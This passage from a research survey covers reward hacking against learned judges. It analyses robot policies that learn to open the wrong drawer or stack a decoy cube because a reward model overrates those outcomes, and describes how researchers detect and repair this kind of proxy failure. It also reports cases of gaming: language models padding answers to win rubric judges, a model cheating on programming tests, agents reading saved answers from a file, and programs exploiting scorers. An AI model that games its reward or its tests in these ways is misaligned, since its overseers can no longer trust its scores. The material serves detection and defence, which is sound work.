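To diagnose Robometer's errors, Luo and colleagues rescored saved videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score for each kind of outcome fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", the average for attempts that had opened the top drawer stayed near 0.6 when it should have risen, while the average for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Robometer's scores distinguished a drawer task from a cup task, but did not reflect which drawer the instruction specified.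 RoboReward-8B made the same error.

Robometer's training may explain this. If a video is paired with an instruction from a different scene, the judge can reject the pair without distinguishing the object named in the instruction from a similar one. Luo and colleagues recommend training judges on examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Why success and failure rose together

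The success rate and the rate of a particular kind of failure can rise together, even if the judge ranks success above that failure. This follows from the earlier formula for a KL penalty, which multiplies each outcome's starting share by exp(score / penalty) and then rescales.

Suppose the policy starts with 17.2 per cent successes, 14.1 per cent wrong-object failures and 68.7 per cent other failures, as in the drawer task, and the judge gives these outcomes made-up scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1. With a penalty of 0.5, the three multipliers are:

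- success: exp(0.6 / 0.5) = 3.32
- wrong-object failure: exp(0.55 / 0.5) = 3.00
- other failure: exp(0.1 / 0.5) = 1.22

Multiplying the starting shares by these numbers gives 0.571, 0.424 and 0.839, which add up to 1.834. Dividing each by that total gives shares of about 31, 23 and 46 per cent. Successes and wrong-object failures both gain share because both score well above the starting average of 0.25, and the share of other failures falls.

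Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the general condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of language models that agree with a user's mistakes. Under weak optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the model's output as a whole. A bad behaviour can therefore become more common even when a good one scores higher.

The order of the top two scores matters more with stronger optimisation. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller penalties, and also for a judge that scores wrong-object failures at 0.65 instead of 0.55.

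| Penalty | Success, if wrong object scores 0.55 | Wrong object, at 0.55 | Success, if wrong object scores 0.65 | Wrong object, at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 23% | 30% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

At a penalty of 0.5, the two judges produce similar results, and the success rate gives little warning about the second. Much stronger optimisation nearly eliminates wrong-object failures under the first judge and nearly eliminates successes under the second. (Real scores also vary within each outcome, so under strong pressure the highest individual scores matter more than the averages.)

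Luo and colleagues saw the second pattern in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training left the policy unchanged and could only choose which of 24 fixed sequences of random noise to feed into it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Tracking successes would have revealed the problem here, but the failure is harder to spot under moderate optimisation, when success is still rising.

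### Predictions made before training

An explanation fitted to one result after the fact could be wrong, so Luo and colleagues also made predictions. In their second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube (the target) on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations split evenly between stacking the target and stacking the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. A wrong-object failure here meant stacking the decoy.

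They scored the starting policy's attempts with Robometer and predicted what training would do in three arrangements. They then did at least three training runs in each, and tested the policies on 128 seeds per decoy colour.

| Position of target | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
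| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. With a near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube was there. In the first arrangement, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.67 and stacks of the target 0.55, so training favoured the decoy. Swapping the cubes reversed this, with 0.52 for the decoy and 0.73 for the target. When training rewarded true success, as recorded by the simulator, it removed the wrong stacks in every arrangement.

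In the third arrangement, Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy very low scores, so the target's position scored higher on average across both decoy colours. The policy chose the same position for both colours, so it learned to take the target even beside a near-red decoy. If Luo and colleagues had applied the formula to each colour separately, they would have predicted more wrong stacks with the near-red decoy.

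Their success therefore depended on knowing which outcomes training could replace with which others. In the drawer task, training could turn an attempt that would have achieved little into a wrong-object failure, so the right comparison was with the average of all attempts. In the stacking task, the policy mainly switched between the two cubes, so the right comparison was with stacks of the target. The drawer comparison would have given the wrong answer in the second arrangement, where wrong stacks disappeared even though the decoy's 0.52 was well above the overall average of 0.34.

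### A check before training begins

By the same reasoning, a researcher can check for this risk using only *rollouts* (complete runs) of the starting policy. The researcher labels each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the judge. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes they could replace, training will probably make them more common.

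The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine of their main studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. It would also have worked with videos of the physical robot, where the starting policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all its attempts averaged 0.10. Without a simulator, a person can label a few hundred videos by hand.

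Nine out of nine is a strong record, but the studies cover only two tasks, and most use Robometer or a variant of it. The check also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. When Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the first drawer experiment afterwards, it gave a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, while the measured rise was 10.2 points.

A more serious limitation is that the check works only if someone thinks of the failure in advance and the starting policy produces it often enough to measure. The wrong drawer was easy to anticipate and already appeared in one attempt in seven. The check would have missed something like Krcah's toppling creature, which evolved in response to the score, because reweighting the starting policy's behaviour can't predict behaviour that the policy never produces.

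### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts failures, gentler training only delays them. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures kept rising as Robometer training moved the policy further from its starting point, so they changed the images given to the judge.

After each attempt, their program takes the simulator's saved states and moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, leaving the robot and the named object unchanged. It then redraws the eight frames and gives them to the same judge with the same instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the attempt no longer looks like progress.

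On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Three training runs with the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on completion produced. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, three runs ended with no wrong stacks and between 102 and 106 successes in 128 attempts. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

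A control showed that the effect came from putting the objects back. When the program redrew the frames without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased in both tasks.

Two simpler repairs failed. One subtracted the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer, but since Robometer couldn't tell the drawers apart, this made its ranking worse. The other gave no reward if any object the instruction didn't name moved more than a millimetre. Successful attempts usually nudged another drawer, so this rule removed the reward for most of them as well. Training with it reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

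Re-rendering the frames needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and alter its past states, and a list of the objects that should not count. It can't help if the robot fools the judge with the named object, for example by holding the right cube so that it only appears to rest on the block. It could also hide damage, because if the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the program stands the glass up again before the judge gets the pictures. If a task requires the robot to move something the instruction doesn't mention, putting that object back could make a success look impossible.

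In both tasks, training on the simulator's own measurement of success was also possible and worked at least as well. The repair would be more useful where success is hard to define but irrelevant objects are easy to list, though it would also be harder to confirm there that the repair had worked.

Other repairs need labelled examples. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator, and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. With the second starting policy, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But many of the attempts came from policies already optimised in earlier training, so collecting them took more work than sampling from the starting policy.

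*From Demonstrations to Rewards* uses a few correct demonstrations to improve the judge's instruction. A second model keeps rewriting the instruction until the judge stops approving clips that end before the task is finished. In a task where a robot moves a can, the judge approved 26 per cent of unfinished clips with the original wording. With the new wording it approved none, but it also rejected 31 per cent of finished ones. All the clips came from correct demonstrations, so none showed the robot working on the wrong object. The new wording often describes the object in more detail, which might help the judge reject that error too, but the demonstrations can't be used to test this.

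Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrustRoboReward* that judging progress alone invites exploitation because it never tests whether the judge understands the scene. They also train their judge to assess answers to questions about each video. This might teach a judge to tell similar objects apart, which Robometer could not do.

### What an artificial life search lacks

Artificial life simulators also record their own state. Particle Life stores an exact position for each of its 5,000 particles. But it has no equivalent of the 54-millimetre rule, which gives a verdict based on the position of a drawer. If researchers could write such a rule for "a caterpillar", they would hardly need CLIP. In Baid and colleagues' version of the search, a second model generates new targets as the search proceeds, so nobody could write all the rules beforehand even if each one were easy to write.

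A program could still use the simulator's state to check whether a cluster of particles stays together and moves, much as Cvjetko and colleagues tested whether patterns in Lenia survived. A caterpillar that froze or crumbled would fail. A cluster that passed might look nothing like a caterpillar, so a person would have to judge the resemblance.

The check before training is difficult to use for a similar reason. Random settings of Particle Life may produce neither caterpillars nor convincing fakes, which leaves nothing to compare. Researchers could wait until the search finds some candidates, ask people to label them, and then compare the scores of the real caterpillars and the fakes. If the search keeps only one winner, as Kumar and colleagues' does, they should compare the highest scores instead of the averages, because the search will keep a fake that outscores every real caterpillar.

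Putting the other objects back is even harder in Particle Life, because a caterpillar exists only once the particles have formed it, and the same types of particle make up everything around it. A drawer, by contrast, exists before the robot touches it, and the instruction specifies which drawer matters.

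## How to detect that score and target have parted

No single measurement can confirm that an artificial life search found what people wanted, but several weaker checks are available, some during the search and some after it. The evidence on how well these checks work comes from language models and searches for computer programs, not from artificial life.

### Plotting a second curve

The easiest check is to record a reference measure alongside the score as the search proceeds. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines two terms that help interpret these measurements. A search shows *overoptimisation* when the score rises from one checkpoint to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls. The *gap relative to the start* is the current gap between score and target minus the gap before any optimisation. The subtraction removes the judge's initial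 bias and leaves what the search has added.

Wahi illustrates this with a made-up system that can produce five different outputs. The judge gives its top score, 1, to an output that is worth only 0.1 and appears once in 200 draws. It also overrates a second rare output. If a program draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the averages are:

| Outputs drawn | Score | Target | Gap relative to start |
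|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The gap is already growing at eight draws, where the target peaks, so a growing gap is an early warning but not in itself a reason to stop. The table also shows why two measurements are too few. Someone who compared only the first output with the best of 100 would find almost no change in quality and miss that the best of eight was more than twice as good.

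A search may also fail without overoptimisation in this sense, either by exploiting the judge from its first round or by raising the score while quality stays the same. In one of Wahi's own systems, a program rewrote the instructions of an agent that checks documents for violations. The share of the agent's explanations that a judge approved rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent because the new instructions copied wording the judge tended to approve. The agent was no more precise at finding violations, so the second curve would have been flat.

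CLIP's match score and a rating from 1 to 5 are on different scales, so a researcher has to convert them to a common scale before computing the gap. Both can be expressed in standard deviations above the average for random settings, although this sets the initial gap to zero by construction. A researcher can compare whether the two curves are rising or falling without any conversion.

### What a bias can and cannot do to the curves

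If a reference measure is always 0.2 too low, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one checkpoint's value from another's, so the measure still rises and falls with the target. The same holds for a judge that always scores 0.3 too high. If both biases are constant, the reference measure and the judge's score move together. When one rises while the other falls, at least one of the biases must have changed as the outputs changed.

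When the two scores diverge, the reference measure may be the one that is wrong. For example, if a second judge marks down dark pictures and the search moves from crowded frames to a single bright creature on a black background, that judge's score could fall while the creatures get better. Proxy failure could produce the same curves, so someone has to look at the outputs on which the two measures disagree. Curves that rise together don't rule out proxy failure either, because both judges may increasingly overrate the same thing.

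### A stronger judge kept out of training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a second judge in this way while training language models to answer medical and science questions. Each training question had a checklist of about 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria an answer met, and the score was the weighted share it approved. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to new questions. Claude is a stronger model from a different company, but it costs about 20 times as much, so it was affordable for occasional checks but not for training.

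They tracked four quantities: Claude's score, the difference between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini approved and Claude rejected (*overclaiming*), and the score on the training questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. Claude's score then fell from its peak of 31.2 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. On the science questions, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

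Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a changing bias in Claude could have produced these curves, so they examined the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. This supports their conclusion that the answers had become worse, though no humans rated them.

Their remedy is to remove a random part of each checklist from the score at every training step. The same shortened checklist applies to all answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable. An answer that earns its score from one stock phrase loses that advantage whenever the matching criterion is missing, while an answer that is better in many ways usually still wins. The table gives percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the peak.

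| Questions | Checklist used in training | Claude's peak score | Claude's later score | Overclaiming | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Full | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical | About half, at random | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science | Full | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science | About half, at random | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

The difference between these runs does not show in the training score. Dropout reduced the decline, but Claude's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Removing about 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

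Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but results can vary between runs. For a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, dropping half the criteria gave a later score of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, against 23.2 without dropout. The 7-point gain on science questions is larger than this 3.1-point difference between runs, but the 2-point gain on medical questions is not.

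A prompt search could copy the idea by scoring each round with a few phrasings of the prompt, chosen at random from many. Near-duplicate phrasings would weaken the effect. If three phrasings reward the same flaw and the program drops each independently with probability one half, all three are absent in only one round in eight. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together improved Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs.

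Wahi points out that new inputs and new judges catch different problems, so neither check can replace the other. In artificial life, running the winner from other starting states and scoring it with CLIP again would reveal a result that depends on one lucky start, while scoring the original frames with another network would reveal one that depends on CLIP's quirks.

### When several judges disagree

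A researcher who can afford several judges can also watch how much they disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what such disagreement measures. In a simple version of their model, each judge's score for a candidate has three parts:

score = target + shared error + own error

Suppose J judges have independent errors of their own, with equal variance. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Then:

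variance of the mean score's error = variance of shared error + (variance of own errors) / J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × variance of own errors

The shared error appears only in the first formula. It remains after the judges' scores are averaged, and their disagreement does not reveal it. If three judges each give a winner 0.30, its target value may be 0.30 with no error, or 0.10 with a shared error of 0.20. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the panel.

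Disagreement between judges is most informative when it grows during a search that maximises only one judge's score. Suppose three judges usually agree to within 0.02 on random candidates, but the winner gets 0.40 from the judge used in the search and about 0.25 from the other two. The search has probably exploited errors in the first judge. If the search maximised the average of all three, close agreement on the winner would be much weaker evidence that the score still tracks the target, because the search can exploit errors the judges share. Judges can also disagree harmlessly when one gives higher scores for a particular prompt, so the winner should be compared with random candidates for the same prompt.

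A panel of judges does not always prevent the failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgements of several models. The trained model's accuracy on mathematics questions rose and then fell while the panel's score kept rising, as had happened with a single judge.

### How much judges have in common

Judges share more errors than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten judges, made from five open language models with two styles of prompt each. Every judge had to say which of two answers was better, and the researchers recorded its mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is:

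n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The mistakes of more accurate judges overlapped more. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Part of this overlap could come from wrong labels in the test set, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed the correlation for their ten weaker judges, but those judges already made so many mistakes that a few bad labels would matter less.

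Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker, open models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strongest judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine judges were worth about two independent ones, and that the best judge alone beat the panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

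All these judges assessed text. It is unknown whether image judges overlap as much on frames from artificial life, though some fooling images transfer between networks. A good second judge for a prompt search would come from a different company and receive different information from the first, such as the whole video instead of the last frame.

A panel of judges can still help. Afrin and Shihab had judges pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics questions. Five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. More elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores did no better than a plain average.

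The reference measure has errors too. If it underrates a candidate, every judge in the panel appears to overrate that candidate, which looks the same as a shared error. In theory, two reference measures with independent errors solve this. The researcher calculates the panel's apparent error against each one, and the covariance between the two results excludes the noise in both references. In practice, independence is difficult to arrange and to verify. When Afrin and Shihab used two learned judges from different model families as references, their rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended ones. On the open-ended questions, the choice of reference could reverse the conclusion. Human ratings and a measurement of the simulator's state would be a more promising pair.

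### Asking people about the right candidates

Human ratings come closest to the target, but they are expensive, so the choice of what to rate matters. A random sample of everything the search tried contains hardly any of the top scorers, and agreement between the judge and people may vanish among those, as it did in the archive of stories. Researchers can include enough top scorers by *stratifying* the sample, which means dividing the candidates into bands by score and sampling each band separately.

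Suppose a search tries 10,000 candidates, and people rate 50 from each of three bands. A candidate is overrated if it scores much higher than people think it should.

| Band | Candidates | Overrated in the sample | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | 100 | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Next 9 per cent | 900 | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| The rest | 9,000 | 1 of 50 | 2% |

Weighting each rate by the size of its band gives 0.01 × 40 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.1 per cent overall. An unstratified sample of 150 would have estimated the same overall rate but included only one or two candidates from the top band. The researcher would have concluded that the judge is nearly always right, although it is wrong 40 per cent of the time in the top band, which is where the winner comes from.

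*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a related example with 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects. A check that finds only one of them appears to detect half of all defects, and a check that finds both appears perfect.

A check can find no fakes even when some winners are fake. If a fraction p of winners are fakes, the chance that 100 independent winners include none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p = 0.0295, so finding no fakes in 100 winners rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3 per cent. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes about 300 winners. If the raters recognise only four in five fakes, the limit from 100 winners rises from about 3 to 3.7 per cent.

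The calculation assumes that the winners are independent. A hundred slightly mutated copies of one creature are closer to a single observation, so each winner has to come from a separate search, and a large audit requires many searches. Raters should not know which candidates scored well, and they should watch the whole run, because the last frame is the same picture that CLIP scored.

### Testing the winner itself

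Some failures show up when a researcher reruns a search's winning candidate under different conditions. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) did this for 600 searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrote programs. The programs were scored by hand-written code rather than a learned judge.

In one task, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three, yet scored about five times as high as the best program from independent sampling. Once the researchers gave credit only for complete schedules, evolution's advantage on that task shrank to between 2 and 4 per cent. The table shows what each scorer accepted and the number of searches whose best program exploited it.

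| Task | Accepted by the scorer | Searches affected |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data | Cost understated | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | 2 per cent of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | No invalid answers | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | No invalid answers | 0 of 120 |

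Only three searches found the scheduling exploit, but it became the headline result because the researchers kept the best result from all the searches. When a different language model wrote the programs, none of the 118 winners they checked used the exploit, although the scorer was equally vulnerable to it. Finding no exploits among the winners therefore doesn't establish that a scorer is sound.

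Rerunning the programs and counting the scheduled transactions exposed the first exploit but not the understated cost. The scorer took its prices from network data that the program itself had submitted, so a rerun repeated the error. Oved and colleagues found this error by comparing the submitted network with the original.

The scorers for circles and triangles checked that each answer was valid, and the researchers found no exploits there. Someone could add a similar check to the other scorers in a few lines of code, such as a requirement to schedule every transaction. A learned judge such as CLIP can't be repaired so directly, because no validity test exists for "a caterpillar". A researcher can instead change everything around the judge and check whether the result holds.

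| Test of the winner | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| New starting states | Lucky starts, patterns that need exact placement | Fakes that form every time |
| Longer runs | Creatures that dissolve after the last scored step | Durable objects that only look right |
| Changed colours, slight blur, shifted view | Exploits that depend on exact pixels or colours | Fakes with a convincing overall shape |
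| Separate code for simulation, drawing and scoring | Bugs and numerical errors | Errors in the judge |

Luo and colleagues altered the rendering for their robots in a more targeted way. In artificial life, a row of coloured clumps that CLIP misidentifies as a caterpillar could pass all four tests, so the tests reduce the work for human raters but do not replace the raters.

Even a genuine winner will usually score lower when rerun, because selection favours candidates that had some luck the first time. The researcher should therefore run the same tests on the runners-up. A winner that drops a little and stays ahead is much less suspicious than one that drops below candidates it had easily beaten.

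The need for separate code is easy to underestimate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on systems in commercial use, describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the surrounding code could not read, and the code silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program kept the broken instructions. An artificial life search could fail in the same way if its drawing code turned a crashed simulation into a blank frame that happened to score well.

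### Reading the judge's internal activity

A judge may contain information about a candidate that its score discards. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such information from judges that rate a language model's answers. Such a judge turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and then reduces the list to one score. The researchers trained a small network, the Auditor, to estimate from this list whether the answer was genuinely good.

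The Auditor needs examples of exploits, so the researchers trained it and a second model, the Hacker, against each other. The Hacker learned to produce answers that scored highly and escaped the Auditor's detection. Not every high-scoring Hacker answer is bad, so the researchers had to select the examples. For each question, they took a good and a bad answer from a human preference dataset and found the direction from the bad answer to the good one in the judge's internal representation. They treated a Hacker answer as a likely exploit if it outscored the good answer but lay in a different direction, also measured from the bad answer.

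They then tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with scores above 0.85.

| Measure | Average for genuine answers | Average for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

When the researchers reduced the reward for answers that the Auditor judged untrustworthy, training produced fewer exploits. One model cheated on programming tests in 3.8 per cent of cases before training, 56.9 per cent after ordinary training and 18.4 per cent after training with the Auditor.

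The separation between the two groups may be partly superficial. The Auditor's genuine training examples came from a dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so it could have learned to recognise the Hacker's style. Results on other tests were also weaker. The Auditor misclassified between 4 and 9 per cent of high-scoring answers, but its average AUROC was 0.82. Error rates that low would imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the same examples, so the AUROC must come from a harder set. Auditors trained on either flattery or needlessly long answers worked fairly well on the other, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Between either of these and cheating on programming tests, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

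A researcher could train a small classifier on the judge's embeddings of frames that people had labelled as convincing or unconvincing. A CLIP embedding contains hundreds of numbers, and the match to a prompt uses only one combination of them. Nobody has reported trying this method. It requires access to the judge's internal numbers, which rules out judges that a company offers only as a service, but CLIP and DINOv2 are open. The classifier could not detect anything that the frame leaves out. If the classifier became part of the score, the search could exploit its errors too.

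### A judge that did well on its own test

Every learned reference measure needs a test against people, but that test can mislead if it uses the same examples the measure was tuned on. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an LLM judge scored code directories from 1 to 5. It matched the engineers' scores 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories used to tune its instructions, but only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 with the same instructions.

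Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the tuning had adapted the instructions to those 15 cases. Luck could also account for some of the difference, because 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent. The source of the labels may also have contributed. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and the labels for the other 39 came from a language model that the team had adjusted until it came within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. For most of the full set, the test therefore measured agreement with another model rather than with people.

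Four rounds of changes to the scoring criteria did not help, and agreement on the full set stayed between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent. It rose to 51.9 per cent only when the team made the judge write its reasons before its score, so that it could no longer produce a score first and then justify it.

For a judge that will guide a search, the *false-pass rate*, the share of failed attempts that the judge approves, is also a better measure to rely on than overall agreement. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this rate. A search can usually replace a good candidate that the judge rejects, but it keeps a bad candidate that the judge approves. In the paper's test on customer-service agents, a judge with criteria learned from labelled attempts had a false-pass rate of 11.5 per cent, compared with 17.3 per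 cent for a generic judge, though the two did not differ significantly in overall agreement. The improvement rests on only three attempts, so it is better evidence for the choice of measure than for the method. For a prompt search, the most useful false-pass rate would come from failed candidates near the top of the score range.

Wahi also plants *canaries*, test cases that no honest system can pass. One set of 47 contract questions accidentally included a case whose official answer was nonsense. When agents scored 47 out of 47, the team discovered that the agents had been reading saved answers from a file. Without access to the file, they scored 68.1 per cent. A passed canary is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system exploited the test, because the pass can have an innocent cause. The method may also miss exploits that don't affect the canaries.

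### A proposal for one search

The following is an untested proposal for combining these checks in a Lenia search with the prompt "a caterpillar". It assumes the settings that Kumar and colleagues used: 10,000 rounds of sixteen candidates, runs of 256 steps, and CLIP scoring the last frame.

1. Before searching, the researcher writes down the question that raters will answer, for example how much a creature resembles a crawling caterpillar on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters will watch a 20-second video of 1,024 steps, four times the length of a scored run.

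2. The researcher draws 300 random settings and records three things for each: CLIP's score, the score of a second judge that receives frames from the whole run, and simple measurements of the simulator's state, such as how far the largest body travels and how much of it survives. These give the starting point for every curve. If the sample already includes convincing fakes, the check on initial rollouts from the robot experiments applies here too.

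3. The program runs five separate searches for the caterpillar. As a canary, it runs a sixth for something that Lenia almost certainly cannot produce, such as "a page of printed text". If CLIP's score rises as far above its random average for the printed page as for the caterpillar, a rise of that size is poor evidence of a caterpillar.

4. Each search saves its best candidate after rounds 1, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. The program reruns each saved candidate 20 times for 1,024 steps, with small changes to the starting pattern, and plots all the measures. This adds about 0.4 per cent to the cost of the searches. If CLIP's score rises while the second judge's falls at two checkpoints in a row, the search pauses and someone watches the videos.

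5. At least two raters, who do not know the scores, watch 160 videos in random order. They include 40 random settings, 40 candidates from the lower-scoring half of the caterpillar searches, 40 from the top 1 per cent, and the 40 saved candidates from those five searches. Watching them takes each rater about 53 minutes.

6. The researcher puts the five winners and their runners-up through the remaining tests, with changed colours, a slight blur, and separately written code that uses smaller time steps.

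The combination of results suggests what to do next:

| CLIP's score | Second judge | Human ratings | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rise | The search is working | Continue, and publish the ratings with the scores |
| Rises | Falls | Fall | Proxy failure | Return to the best-rated checkpoint |
| Rises | Rises | Fall | Both judges share an error | Find a reference with different information |
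| Rises | Falls | Rise | The second judge's bias has changed | Replace the second judge |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | The optimiser or the substrate is at fault | Search for longer or try a richer substrate |

When a researcher picks the best-rated of 40 checkpoints, the ratings become part of the search and some of the chosen checkpoint's rating will be luck, so new raters should judge the final choice. Even if they approve all five winners, the true failure rate for such searches could be as high as 45 per cent, by the same calculation that gave 3 per cent for 100 winners. Their approval is good evidence about those five creatures, but the next search will need its own audit.
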